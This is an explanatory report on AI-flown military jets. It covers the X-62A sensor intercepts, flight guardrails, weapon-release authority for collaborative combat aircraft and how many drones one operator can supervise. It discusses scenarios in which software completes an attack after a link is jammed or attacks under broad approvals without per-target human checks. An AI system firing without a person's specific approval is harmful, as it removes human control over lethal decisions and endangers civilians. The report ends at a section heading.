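In April 2026, in a test called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A's agent used live data from an infrared sensor, which detects the heat of other aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). It no longer received its target's position from the target, a T-38 two-seat training jet. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor and developed the agent, reports that the agent flew the X-62A into a tactical position against the T-38 in each of 27 intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force disclosed the tests only on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

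A single infrared sensor measures direction well but does not directly measure distance. An aircraft 20 kilometres away that crosses at 200 metres per second moves across the sky at the same rate as one 40 kilometres away that crosses at 400. Software has to estimate the distance indirectly, for example from how the target's direction changes when the aircraft carrying the sensor turns. The sensor's advantage is that it sends out no signal that could warn the target.

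New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests used simulated sensor data so engineers could study one problem at a time. A safety pilot was aboard every flight.

Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. If the T-38 flew a steady course, the 27 intercepts show that the agent could steer by a real sensor, but little about how the agent would fight. Lockheed Martin says the sensor-equipped X-62A tracked the T-38 and fed data to the agent, so the agent may have received a ready-made track instead of having to pick the jet out of a noisy infrared picture.

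### A switch for the pilot and limits for the software

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Unlike the X-62A, which is one of a kind, this aircraft is one of a group of standard F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under the VENOM programme. The conversion kit lets software control the flight and the sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays on board to monitor the agent and can use a switch to hand over control or take it back.

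DARPA reports no result against an opponent. It plans to use the converted jets to test software agents for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft.

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to flip a switch, so some of its protection has to come from software limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system, Guardrails, on the X-62A. Guardrails repeatedly calculates whether a standard recovery, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. If the recovery would leave a wide margin, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system blends in more of the recovery commands until they fully replace the pilot's.

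Suppose the aircraft has to stay above 3,000 metres and needs 600 metres to recover from its current dive. Guardrails would start to reduce the dive somewhere above 3,600 metres and would have full control by 3,600 metres. The Auto GCAS system on F-16s instead intervenes only at the last moment, when it takes full control at once.

Guardrails kept the X-62A within limits on g, height and area in 14 scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break them. A person gave the commands in all five flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Kohler reports that the Air Force also tested improved safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the real X-62A in April 2026, but gives no results.

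Limits like these can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground or leaving an exercise area, but they cannot be used to check whether it is chasing the right target.

### Bad data and deceptive opponents

When an agent performs badly outside the simulator, engineers may not know whether the fault lies in its flying or in the information it receives. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an unmanned interceptor that performed poorly in its first flights under a trained agent. The engineers then gave it a virtual target that existed only as data. The agent intercepted this target both when it was stationary and when it moved, so the original problem was probably in detecting the real target.

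The same flights produced behaviour that had never appeared in the simulator. Each training run ended when the aircraft reached its target, but in flight the aircraft continued through the virtual target and sometimes turned sharply to find it again. With a real target, the aircraft would have collided before it could turn, but in other tasks an agent's behaviour just after the point where its training runs ended could be dangerous.

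Real sensors fail in many ways. *Search* mentions radar warning receivers that report nonexistent threats, radars that give ambiguous distances and speeds, and infrared cameras that lose targets that blend into the sky. If an aircraft loses GPS, its position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At 0.8 nautical miles an hour, the error after half an hour is about 740 metres.

An enemy will try to cause such errors with jamming, decoys or deceptive movements. An agent trained only on exact data has not learned to allow for them. As a step towards flying real aircraft, Pope and colleagues planned to add incomplete and estimated information to their simulator.

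An enemy could also look for tactics that a particular agent handles badly. How well the separately trained versions performed depended on the opponent and the starting positions. Even the final agent, which beat its human opponent 5–0, lost 15 of 100 fights against one of its early versions and 26 of 100 against a version that shot more cautiously. An enemy that has studied an agent could practise against a copy thousands of times before meeting it in the air.

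### Ten against ten

Fights between groups are harder because each aircraft also has to choose which aircraft to attack and which to help. If each of ten aircraft can pick any of ten opponents, there are ten billion possible assignments. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents for such battles in simulation. Each agent learned to attack, to seek a position behind an enemy and to flee, and a "commander" policy learned when to use each of these skills.

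These agents won 80 per cent of their ten-against-ten battles, but against weak opponents. The enemy aircraft had fixed odds of attacking (40 per cent), seeking a better position (40 per cent) or fleeing (20 per cent), whereas a competent human group would adapt to what the agents did. People can join the simulated battles from a cockpit, on either side, but Selmonaj and colleagues report no results from battles with human participants.

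### Pilots against software since 2020

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights with software at the controls as now routine, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Valpiani, who later ran the AIR programme, said in July 2026 that many hard questions remain about how well AI performs in the confusion of war and how far people can trust it.

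The public results against human pilots still come from simulators, and they do not all favour software. In Thirtyacre's virtual-reality dogfights, pilots on average had the advantage over a software opponent despite a delay on their controls, but they also had the better aircraft. The X-62A and the F-16 it fought in 2023 were much more alike, but the software flying the X-62A received its opponent's exact position. The score of that fight remains secret.

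## What does a fighter pilot who directs unmanned aircraft still decide?

The US Air Force plans to send unmanned jets into combat under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. A pilot in a crewed fighter or an operator on the ground gives an unmanned jet a task, and software on board, rather than a remote pilot, chooses the manoeuvres. The person still decides what the aircraft should do, where it may go and whether an unknown aircraft is an enemy. The Air Force also says that a person decides on every weapon release, but it has not explained in its statements about the 2026 tests whether one decision may cover several targets.

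### From an order to a manoeuvre

CCAs respond to "intent-based" commands, which specify what the aircraft should achieve and let software work out how, as Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command explained at a conference (Aerospace America, 2026). Tyler Gavin, an engineer at Anduril, said there that his company chose not to build a stick and throttle for flying its jet remotely.

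Public examples of such orders are scarce. Bolt Flight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes an F-22 pilot directing an MQ-20, an older unmanned jet that stands in for a CCA in tests. The pilot had it fly to points on a map, patrol an area and go through the steps of attacking an airborne threat. During a flight on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

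Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to look for enemy aircraft in an area 80 kilometres ahead. The pilot marks the area on the tablet, sets a minimum height and bars the CCA from a neutral country's airspace. The pilot can change any part of the order before sending it.

The CCA's mission software then turns the order into a plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) distinguishes this software from the flight software, which handles take-off, landing and following a set path. Shield AI says its mission software, Hivemind, can find a way around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions without human help. In the example, Hivemind might choose a route east of the neutral airspace and decide when to turn at each end of the patrol. The pilot can replace the plan by sending a new order, but does not approve each turn.

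The flight software follows the planned path and keeps the aircraft stable, and the pilot cannot control this step directly. To stop a turn, the pilot has to change the task, for instance by ordering the CCA home. The mission software then gives the flight software a new path.

Meanwhile, the CCA sends back its position, its status and data on any aircraft its sensors detect. If it finds an unidentified aircraft, software can help assess the threat and recommend an attack. Borger said operators still confirm that the target is hostile and authorise weapon release. In the example, the pilot could refuse, send the CCA closer for a better look, or assign the attack to another aircraft.

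A slow link hardly affects orders like these. If the patrol order arrives two seconds late, a CCA flying at 250 metres per second has travelled another 500 metres towards an area 80 kilometres away.

A pilot who does not choose an unmanned aircraft's manoeuvres may misread them. If the aircraft suddenly turns back, it may be avoiding a missile, or it may have a fault. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who tests autonomous flight software at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, said his team had recommended ways for a cockpit to show what the software is doing and what it will do next.

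### When the link drops

In its announcements of the CCA tests, the Air Force does not explain what the aircraft does if it loses its link. Reapers and other remotely piloted aircraft usually follow a route their crew loaded beforehand, either towards home or to a place where they circle until the link returns. A CCA could do the same. It could also continue its patrol, since its software does not need a person to direct each turn. The aircraft's response to a lost link will matter in combat, because a CCA that flies ahead of a fighter may be closer to enemy jammers than to its own pilot.

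The Air Force's rule gives part of the answer for weapons. If a missile can launch only after an operator's command, a CCA that cannot receive the command cannot fire. But a jammer might cut the link ten seconds after the pilot approves a shot, before the missile launches. If the software then completes the attack, nobody can stop it, but if it abandons the attack, the enemy can use jamming to cancel approved shots. Before approving a shot, the pilot needs to know which the software will do.

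The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) claims that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This cannot be literally true while an enemy is jamming the link, though it may be true on a test range, where engineers can stop a flight if the link becomes unreliable.

The conference panel also discussed spoofing, in which an enemy sends messages that look genuine. Encryption makes this difficult, but a forged approval could do more harm than a lost link, because the aircraft would act on the approval.

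### Testing the orders in flight

In February 2026, both makers of CCAs flew their aircraft with mission software from the companies the Air Force had selected. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under Sidekick, a Collins Aerospace program, while an operator on the ground sent it commands. General Atomics said the aircraft executed them "with high accuracy", but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives no accuracy figure.

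Anduril tested whether different companies' software could fly the same aircraft. Flight software took the YFQ-44A to a test area, where Hivemind took over and ran a series of prepared exercises. Anduril's own mission software then assumed control and repeated them on the same flight, Gavin told the conference.

The Air Force wants to be able to replace one supplier's software on a CCA with another's without replacing the aircraft. After such a change, the same order from a pilot might produce a different manoeuvre. The CCA could take another route to the patrol area or turn away from a threat sooner, so pilots may need to practise with each supplier's software before they can predict what the aircraft will do.

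McMullen's team at Eglin has tried a harder task with two XQ-58s, unmanned jets about the size of a CCA. The tests began with basic navigation and went on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using software ranging from scripted rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with both XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario, mainly to study the workload of a pilot who flies one aircraft and directs others.

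In these tests, the software had to request permission before each simulated shot. McMullen said creating the agents was easier than connecting them to older aircraft and data links, which engineers had designed without autonomy in mind.

In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), but the fighter pilots did not control the CCAs (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the CCA's software interpreted the directives and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time.

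The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres and tasks the YFQ-44A performed in the test or which software flew it, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight confirms only that a fighter pilot can pass a task to a CCA and have it carried out. Judging how well this works would require knowing how often the pilot had to correct the aircraft and whether the pilot was also dealing with an opponent at the time.

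### Who authorised the missile shots?

The YFQ-44A was the first CCA to fire a missile. In a test that the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026, it launched an AIM-120 AMRAAM over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert, which probably means that it had a working motor but no warhead. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) calls the missile live, but a warhead would have had nothing to destroy.

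The Air Force said in its announcement that the decision to release any weapon belongs "exclusively with a human operator", but it did not say who gave the order in this test or from where. New Atlas writes that a supervisor on the ground gave it and that software then handled the release. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because New Atlas cites only the Air Force, whose announcement does not mention a ground supervisor.

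Anduril called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, which could refer to the target, the operator or both. If the operator was beyond line of sight, the order to fire must have gone through a relay, such as a satellite.

The YFQ-42A followed in November. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that the aircraft fired a live AIM-120 at a digital target over the China Lake range in California. The YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings, but the YFQ-42A can also carry them inside its body, where they are harder for radar to detect.

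It is less clear who authorised the November shot. Neither the manufacturer's announcement, General Atomics' *'Vengeance' First CCA to Fire Munitions from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026), nor Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) identifies the person or the place. The Air Force's general rule implies that a person approved the launch, but it does not specify whether that person was in a ground station or another aircraft.

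A shot at a digital target can test whether the order reaches the aircraft, the software completes the firing steps and the missile separates cleanly, but not whether the aircraft's sensors can find a real opponent or the operator can tell that opponent from a friendly or civilian aircraft.

Australia and Turkey had already fired at real targets from unmanned aircraft. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down an aerial target with an AIM-120, according to Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat UAV Carried Out its First Combat Launch* (2025). After the MQ-28 took off, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took control of it. A crewed F/A-18F fighter then joined them to identify and track the target, and all three aircraft received the target's data.

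The operator in the E-7A controlled the unmanned aircraft, but someone else, such as a commander on the ground, may have held weapon release authority. Still, the test shows that the person who directs an unmanned fighter need not be a fighter pilot. An operator on a radar aircraft does not have to fly it and can stay farther from the enemy than a fighter pilot can, which leaves more attention and probably more time for checking a target.

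The Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced a similar test of its Kizilelma in November 2025. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Now Flying With AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that the aircraft fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile. An earlier TWZ article that Rogoway cites says the aircraft shot down an aerial target. It is unclear who authorised the launch. Both tests were harder than the American ones because the missile had to hit a target, although test-range targets rarely behave like an enemy who expects an attack.

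Less is known about how China would control its unmanned fighters. It displayed several fighter-sized unmanned jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and that November its air force released a video of a GJ-11, an unmanned flying wing, in formation with a crewed J-20 fighter. But flying in formation does not prove that the J-20's crew was directing the GJ-11, as the American flights in the summer of 2026 showed. Some analysts expect the second crew member in the two-seat J-20S to direct unmanned aircraft. China has published little about who would authorise the use of their weapons.

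### Emerald Flag and the production plans

The Air Force scheduled a much larger test, the Emerald Flag exercise, for December 2026. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a plan for both types of CCA to join crewed F-16s, F-22s and F-35s. Together they were to find a threat, share its track, confirm that it was a valid target, choose which aircraft should attack it and complete the attack. A pilot or authorised operator could assign the shot to a crewed fighter or a CCA.

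Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres) from Nevada to Florida for the exercise, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. It would be the first time CCAs had been part of such a large force. The exercise had not finished or produced a result when SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* appeared in early December.

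The Air Force awarded production contracts to both manufacturers in June 2026 and wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of 1,000. It requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft in fiscal 2027. General Atomics says it is building its jets with its own money until the government's funding plans mature.

### What does one approval cover?

The Air Force has worded its rule on weapons in several ways. In the July announcement, it said that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". Earlier, in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, it said that a human keeps authority over release decisions "throughout development and testing", which does not cover later use in combat.

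Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) promises a human in the loop for "all critical decisions" without saying which decisions are critical. A missile launch would surely count. Identifying a radar blip as an enemy bomber might count too, and that identification may determine whether the pilot approves the launch.

All of these statements require a person to make a decision. They allow at least three kinds of approval, which differ in how much the person knows when giving it.

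**One target.** The pilot checks a particular aircraft and approves a missile against it. This is the narrowest approval, but it still leaves some choices to software, such as when to fire. If the software waits 30 seconds for a better shot, the target may have turned for home or crossed paths with another aircraft, so the software has to keep track of which one the pilot approved. After launch, the AMRAAM's own radar could find a different aircraft nearby.

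**A type of target.** The pilot approves attacks on anything that matches a description, as in the imagined defence of the coastal airfield against cruise missiles. The pilot may never see the individual objects that the software attacks, so the approval is only as reliable as the description. A description may work well for low-flying cruise missiles far out at sea and badly for large aircraft near an airport, where a bomber and an airliner can look alike on radar.

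A pilot can approve attacks within a set area for a set period, for example on anything unidentified within a block of airspace for ten minutes. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 150 kilometres in that time, so one that was far outside the area when the pilot gave the approval, and perhaps beyond the range of every sensor, could enter it before the approval ends. A commander can reduce this risk by shortening the period or choosing an area with no civilian traffic.

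With either of the broader approvals, the pilot decides earlier and with less information, though an order could still let the pilot veto each shot before it is fired. Both approvals would also let the aircraft keep fighting if the link failed.

Borger's description best fits the narrowest kind, because he said operators confirm that a target is hostile before they authorise the release. McMullen's tests, in which the software requests permission for each simulated shot, also fit it. Borger linked this practice to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the policy does not require it.

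General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, was less precise after the July shot, saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This is the same rule that Borger described if the parameters include one identified target. But if they include only an area and a type of aircraft, the pilot could authorise several launches at once without knowing what each missile would hit.

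A US Navy demonstration in December 2025 shows how such an order might look. According to the Navy's account, published by ASDNews as *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A target drones over a California range. A simulated F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend set patrol locations. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking".

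The Navy did not say whether a person approved each response or only the original order to defend the area. Nobody fired a real weapon, so the Navy may have had no reason to specify. In combat, an order to defend an area could mean that the aircraft should intercept intruders and wait for permission to shoot, or that it already has permission. The Air Force could rule out such advance permission by requiring the person who approves the use of weapons to know which aircraft each missile is for. Its statements about the 2026 tests do not include that requirement.

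## How many aircraft can one person direct?

How many aircraft one person can direct depends mainly on how often each aircraft needs attention and for how long. Someone who handles aircraft one at a time may manage only about four, even when a simple calculation suggests seven. In a US field exercise, one commander gave orders to more than 80 small robots because software divided the work among them. Attack approvals are much harder to combine, since each new target may need its own check.

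According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, DARPA said in 2019 that military unmanned aircraft normally had at least one operator each. In DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), one mission commander instead supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or GPS, so the aircraft must have relied at times on orders the commander had already given.

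### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can direct before some have to wait for attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it for ground robots from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again, including the time to understand the problem. The formula is:

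*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose an unmanned aircraft can safely fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of an operator's attention. While the first aircraft flies unattended, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of six others and return just as the first needs help again. The fan-out, or number of aircraft one operator can direct, is therefore 60/10 + 1 = 7.

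Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with a robot that drives in a chosen direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A robot that can steer around trees has a longer neglect time. Driving more slowly also lengthens neglect time, but this is no improvement if the robot has to arrive quickly.

In air combat, neglect time can change within minutes. On a quiet patrol, an aircraft might need 20 seconds of attention about every ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 31. In a fight, the same aircraft might need a 10-second decision after only 20 seconds without attention, which reduces the fan-out to 3. An air force that sets the number of aircraft per operator based on patrol conditions will overload its operators when a fight starts.

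Interaction time is difficult to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculated it from how many robots a person could operate and how long each stayed active. For example, if someone can keep five robots busy and each can work alone for 40 seconds, their formula gives an interaction time of 10 seconds.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same approach in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to study how much time a robot leaves its operator for other work. Olsen and Goodrich describe an earlier experiment in which Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot. People completed many more problems when the robot was more autonomous. A fighter pilot who directs unmanned aircraft must also fly the fighter, which leaves less time for each unmanned aircraft.

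### Why seven aircraft may really mean four

The basic formula assumes that the aircraft need help one after another and that the operator notices each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an aircraft spends waiting:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each aircraft in the earlier example waits 10 seconds before the operator turns to it, the fan-out falls from 7 to 60/20 + 1 = 4. Even this is an upper limit, because adding aircraft makes the queue longer.

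Another method gives the same limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each of these aircraft takes up 10 seconds of the operator's time in every 70, so seven would keep the operator busy all the time, five 71 per cent of the time and four 57 per cent.

To see where the waiting comes from, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each direct four simulated unmanned aircraft in attacks on enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 had flying experience, but none had operated real unmanned aircraft. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when threats or targets changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

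Each operator had one of four kinds of software support. The first group had a table of times, and the second had a graphical timeline. The third group had a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. For the fourth group, software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

In the simulation, which ran several times faster than a real mission, aircraft spent an average of 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

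Including the waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent for the group whose software fired by default, and by up to 67 per cent with the other software. The same reductions would cut the seven aircraft in the example to between two and four. The third group struggled most in the busier session, because its members kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. The percentages are rough because each group had only three people, but the experiment shows that helpful advice can itself take up an operator's attention.

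Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to set one limit for every mission because tasks, controls and vehicle behaviour differ so much. They studied what happens when the number of vehicles changes, as it would in combat if an enemy shot some down. In their experiment, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that disappeared.

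People tended to find the task at least as hard when the number of drones fell by two between clips as when it stayed the same. They made more mistakes when the number rose by eight or more. An operator who has just lost two aircraft may not find the work easier right away, and one who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight aircraft may miss things at first. But these people only watched, and real operators would also have to give orders.

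### One order for the whole group

A swarm avoids the fan-out limit because its members coordinate among themselves, so one person can command the group instead of each vehicle. In *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) compare how the operator's work grows with the number of robots. If the robots are independent, doubling their number doubles the work. If the operator must also coordinate them by hand, the work can grow with the square of the number, since 10 robots form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. In an ideal swarm, the work stays the same however many robots there are.

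Drones in a swarm can coordinate by following simple local rules. In flocking, for example, each drone moves away from neighbours that come too close, matches the direction of those nearby and turns back towards the group if it drifts away. An operator can move the whole group by giving every drone a slight pull towards a new place, or by steering a few leaders that the others follow.

A swarm that an operator commands as a single unit needs time to settle after each order. A second order sent too soon can disrupt it, so it may work better when left alone for a while. Walker and colleagues call this "neglect benevolence", and they write that the fan-out formula no longer applies to such a swarm.

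Drones in a swarm can also work from a shared plan. In a system that Walker's team helped build, the commander can point to a building and have the swarm inspect it with a single order, however many drones the job takes. A central computer, the dispatcher, picks nearby drones with suitable cameras, some facing forward for the walls and one facing down for the roof. Each drone plans its own route, and another can replace it when its battery runs low.

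### The OFFSET exercises

DARPA tested this kind of command from 2017 to 2021 in its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, took part in field exercises at urban training sites. The sixth and last exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

The Raytheon team used small wheeled vehicles and multi-rotor drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. The robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives and other objects. A robot could "neutralise" some of these over Bluetooth, or the tag's Bluetooth device could disable the robot. The commander launched each phase of a prepared plan while wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as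 a model on a table.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with an emphatic yes. They studied two commanders, who had both helped develop the system. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were above the overload threshold.

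The commander's workload was higher than average during difficult periods. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving for official visitors. In the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 physical robots, many of them more than once, and 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload. Robots blocked one another's paths over the crowded launch area, and the commander stepped in to clear them sooner than usual.

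The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, though almost nothing was flying. The radio network had failed repeatedly, the control software had crashed, and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, in strong wind, some of the older drones began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not order the other drones back until the display was receiving their positions again.

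One commander felt "red lined" when forced to select each vehicle by hand. The commander had orders to launch only simulated drones, but the dispatcher software would also pick real ones, and there were people near the launch area. Without automatic selection, the commander's work grew with the number of vehicles.

### How many robots, and how many people?

Reports on OFFSET differ in what they count. On the main days when Adams and colleagues collected data, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots. The totals exceeded 100 only with simulated vehicles, which cannot block one another or crash. In the last shift, the team put 140 physical robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work and deployed 110 different vehicles between them.

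The best-supported claim is that one expert commander could run a mission with roughly 80 to 90 physical robots available. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to "up to 250 autonomous vehicles simultaneously" and says that a commander controlled each group alone, but Adams and colleagues describe no shift in which one person commanded 250 physical robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) mentions more than 300 platforms, but that figure combines both teams.

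"One person" also refers only to the person giving the orders. Others changed batteries, watched for accidents and kept the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes the other team's system, lists five roles: a swarm commander who followed the situation, an operator who turned the plan into orders for the robots, a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the network and faulty vehicles, a field operations officer, and support staff. An air force that replaced 80 operators with one commander would still need some of these people.

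The workload figures also lack a direct measure of the commander's visual effort, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used average values from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft. Watching dozens of robots probably takes more visual effort, so the true share of overload may have been higher than 3.1 per cent. However, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, which would have made some periods look busier than they were.

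### Twenty targets in a minute

OFFSET did little to test how a commander approves attacks. The robots' cameras read printed tags and software looked up what each tag represented, so the commander never had to judge whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel.

Suppose 20 drones each find a different target within one minute, and a person needs 10 seconds to check each target and approve or refuse the attack. The person can review six targets in that minute. There are three possibilities for the other 14 drones.

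The drones wait while one person reviews all 20 targets, which takes 200 seconds. If the first target appears at the start of a one-minute period and the last at the end, the last drone waits 140 seconds for a decision. A vehicle driving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 2.3 kilometres in that time.

A person who approves 20 targets as a batch in 10 seconds has half a second for each. That is long enough to make a practised choice between several buttons but not to examine a picture. If the software identifies each target correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a batch of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

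**They attack without approval.** No one has to wait, but the person has given up the decision on those 14 targets.

Giving orders to a swarm is easier because its drones are largely interchangeable. A commander who wants a building inspected does not care which drone photographs the roof. Targets still have to be checked individually, because confirming that one truck carries ammunition is little evidence about another truck two streets away.

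Some grouping is still reasonable. If five drones report the same truck, software can merge the reports, and one check may cover a column of tanks that are clearly travelling together. Software can also put the most urgent targets first, although this influences which ones a person has time to examine. At three seconds each, one person could review all 20 in a minute, but would be more likely to accept whatever the software proposed.

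Another solution is to add reviewers. If each target takes 10 seconds to review, 20 targets a minute require four reviewers and 100 require 17. One commander might still be enough as a swarm grows, but more targets require more reviewers.

A DARPA competition for underground robots, described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), suggests that these checks can be worth the time. Each team could have only one human supervisor. One team had planned for its robots to report the objects they found with very little human involvement, but at its first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong place. A false report could lose a team points, and a similar mistake in an attack could kill someone.

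### Three to eight jets for one pilot

Proposals from officials and companies range from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is unclear how many the US Air Force now expects one person to manage. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 flight directed only one.

Suppose that flying the fighter takes up half of the pilot's attention and that each CCA needs 10 seconds at a time. With three CCAs, the pilot can return to each one every 60 seconds. With eight, the interval is 160 seconds, so each CCA operates without direction for 150 seconds. At 250 metres per second, it flies nearly 38 kilometres in that time. That could be acceptable on a patrol, but in a missile fight the situation might change completely before the pilot got back to the first aircraft.

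The pilot could reduce this work by commanding the CCAs as a group, for example by ordering all eight to defend one area. The software would then divide up the patrol and replace any aircraft that the enemy shot down. Group commands would do little to speed up the approval of shots, however. A pilot who has time to approve only two shots before a missile arrives can approve only two whether there are three CCAs or eight, and even fewer if the pilot also has to evade the missile.

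At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, said that "we risk drowning people in the data". He warned that the mental load already overwhelms operators and argued that pilots need displays that make deciding what to shoot largely intuitive.

This warning is credible because it comes from someone who helps run the office that buys the aircraft, but Cropsey gave no figures for how many CCAs a pilot can handle or how often pilots make mistakes. The problem was already recognized in 2022, when Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, wrote that the Air Force had to make sure directing unmanned aircraft did not overwhelm pilots (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*).

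The simple display Cropsey recommends leaves out information, so software has to filter it. If the display shows a red symbol marked "hostile" but not the weak radar track it is based on, the pilot can decide quickly but has little basis for disagreeing with the label. The Air Force could also give some approvals to an operator on a radar aircraft, as long as the link between the aircraft holds.

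### Large numbers in Ukraine

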